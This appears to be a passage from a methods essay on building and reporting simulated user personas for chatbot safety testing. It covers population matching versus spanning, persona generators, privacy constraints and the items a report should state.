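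Inventing more personas makes a set more varied but doesn't make it a random sample. Doan and colleagues created 743,010 personas. At first, their models produced clichés such as Swiss watchmakers, so the researchers chose each persona's occupation independently of its country. This is a reasonable way to avoid stereotypes, but jobs vary from country to country, so the collection doesn't match any real population.

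Researchers can partly combine the two approaches by measuring how common their personas are among real users. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents with eight personas, defined by whether a user describes a bug clearly and what they believe caused it. It used 20,859 real sessions with a commercial coding assistant to measure how often users start out like each persona and how often they change during a session, and the test reproduces these frequencies. In 53% of the sessions that changed code, the user began with a clear description and no theory of the cause. But the 72 tasks came from public code projects and existing benchmarks rather than from the same sessions, so an agent's success rate doesn't estimate how often it would succeed for those users.

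### Matching a population or spanning it

A set of personas can match the proportions of different kinds of people in a population, or it can cover the range of people who exist. With 50 personas, a set that matched the users in the example would include one vulnerable user. A set that covered the range might include 10 or 20 with quite different vulnerabilities, so it would be better at finding failures but couldn't be used to estimate how common they are. Zhu and colleagues list five ways to choose personas: matching real data, balancing groups, oversampling an important group, covering many backgrounds, and concentrating on people likely to have difficulty. They caution that balanced, exploratory and stress-test sets don't provide estimates of population proportions.

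Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persona Generators* that spanning the range of possible users is the better goal for stress tests, because rare users often cause the critical failures. Their team at Google DeepMind built a program that takes a description such as "clients of food delivery apps in London" and writes a set of personas. It first places each persona on a few relevant scales, such as budget or diet, then fills in the details. To improve the program, the researchers had a language model answer questionnaires as each persona, and measured how widely the answers spread and how large the gaps between them were. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites code, then revised the program over 500 rounds and kept the best versions.

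The team compared its personas with 1,000 real people's answers to a standard personality test. It also showed the personas the default plans of two imaginary services, one for meal delivery and one for moving to London, and recorded their objections. The last two columns give the share of all problems found by any method.

| How the personas were made | Range of real people covered | Meal-delivery problems found | Moving problems found |
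|---|---|---|---|
| Program revised by AlphaEvolve | 62.9% | 76.9% | 78.9% |
| Program revised once by Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.1% | 73.8% | 73.7% |
| Nemotron, based on US demographics | 51.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Concordia, an older program | 44.0% | 61.7% | 68.9% |
| Names only | 28.1% | 15.7% | 46.9% |

The Nemotron personas covered less of the human range, and the distribution of their answers was also further from the real one. This is surprising because their makers based them on population statistics. The likely reason is that a language model tends to play people of every age and occupation as similarly agreeable, so a set of personas can match a population's demographics without matching its behavior.

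The results are less conclusive about the services. The list of problems came from the simulated personas, so it may include objections no customer would raise and leave out common ones. Nemotron was also at a disadvantage in the London task. The personality comparison is stronger because it used real people, although the team had used the same test as one of four templates for its training questionnaires.

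Paglieri and colleagues write that a persona set that spans the full range can later be resampled to match a particular population. This works for the traits they measure if someone knows how common each combination of traits is. But a separate group of real people covered 91.1% of the range by the same measure, so even the best personas missed almost a third of what people covered, and resampling can't add what is missing. It also can't correct a model that plays a rare kind of person badly. A set that spans the population is therefore better for the first stage of a two-stage test, but the second stage still needs real conversations.

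### What privacy allows

The conversations that would make the best personas are often the most private. Anthropic had Claude grade its million conversations, and staff checked only some that users had shared through the feedback button. The conversations it reused to test new models also came from that button. People are unlikely to share conversations they are ashamed of, so test cases built this way will probably include too few of these conversations. The ChatGPT traffic that Williams and colleagues replayed has a similar problem because it excludes people who opted out.

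Adding detail makes the problem worse, because each extra trait leaves fewer people who match. A persona that copies ten facts about a real user may therefore identify that person. Aquilina and colleagues dealt with this by recombining features from different cases so that nobody could trace a persona to an individual. However, this can pair a vulnerability from one case with a trigger from another in a combination that nobody has. Clinicians could check whether the combination is plausible, but not how common it is.

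Another option is to publish statistics instead of conversations. Wu and colleagues report how often real users behave like each persona and how often they switch between personas, which lets others build a similar simulated user without reading anyone's messages. This works for a few broad categories, but a table with many detailed categories could still identify people.

Doan and colleagues use only adult personas because they consider it unethical to simulate minors. Testers who want to know how a chatbot treats teenagers need a different source.

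### What a report should state

The transparency checklist by Batzner and colleagues covers how researchers made their personas. A report that combines personas with a population sample also has to keep the two kinds of result apart. For the chatbot in the example, it might state the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | Conversations with adult users in May, except those who don't share their data |
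| How cases were chosen | 500 random conversations that a classifier flagged as involving a vulnerable user and 500 random others, weighted by group size; separately, eight personas that clinicians based on case reports |
| How the user was played | Real users in the sample; for the personas, a named model with a published prompt and up to 20 messages |
| Conditional failure rate | Flagged conversations: 10%, give or take 2.6 points. Others: no failures in 500, so probably below 0.6%. Personas: 30%, for these eight only |
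| Prevalence | The classifier flagged 2% of conversations |
| Severity | Clinicians judged 5 of the 50 failures in flagged conversations likely to lead to serious injury |

With these items, a reader can assess how the chatbot treats vulnerable users, whatever their share of the population, and can also calculate how many serious failures to expect. Only the calculation requires the prevalence.

Reports leave out severity more often than any other item. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. A scale from 1 to 5 doesn't show whether one failure rated 5 is as bad as five rated 1, so a report that combines severity with failure rates has to include the weighting it uses. It should also describe what information the judge had about the user. Kempermann and colleagues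 had their judge consider how likely advice was to cause harm and how serious that harm would be, and its ratings for vulnerable users depended heavily on the information it had about them.
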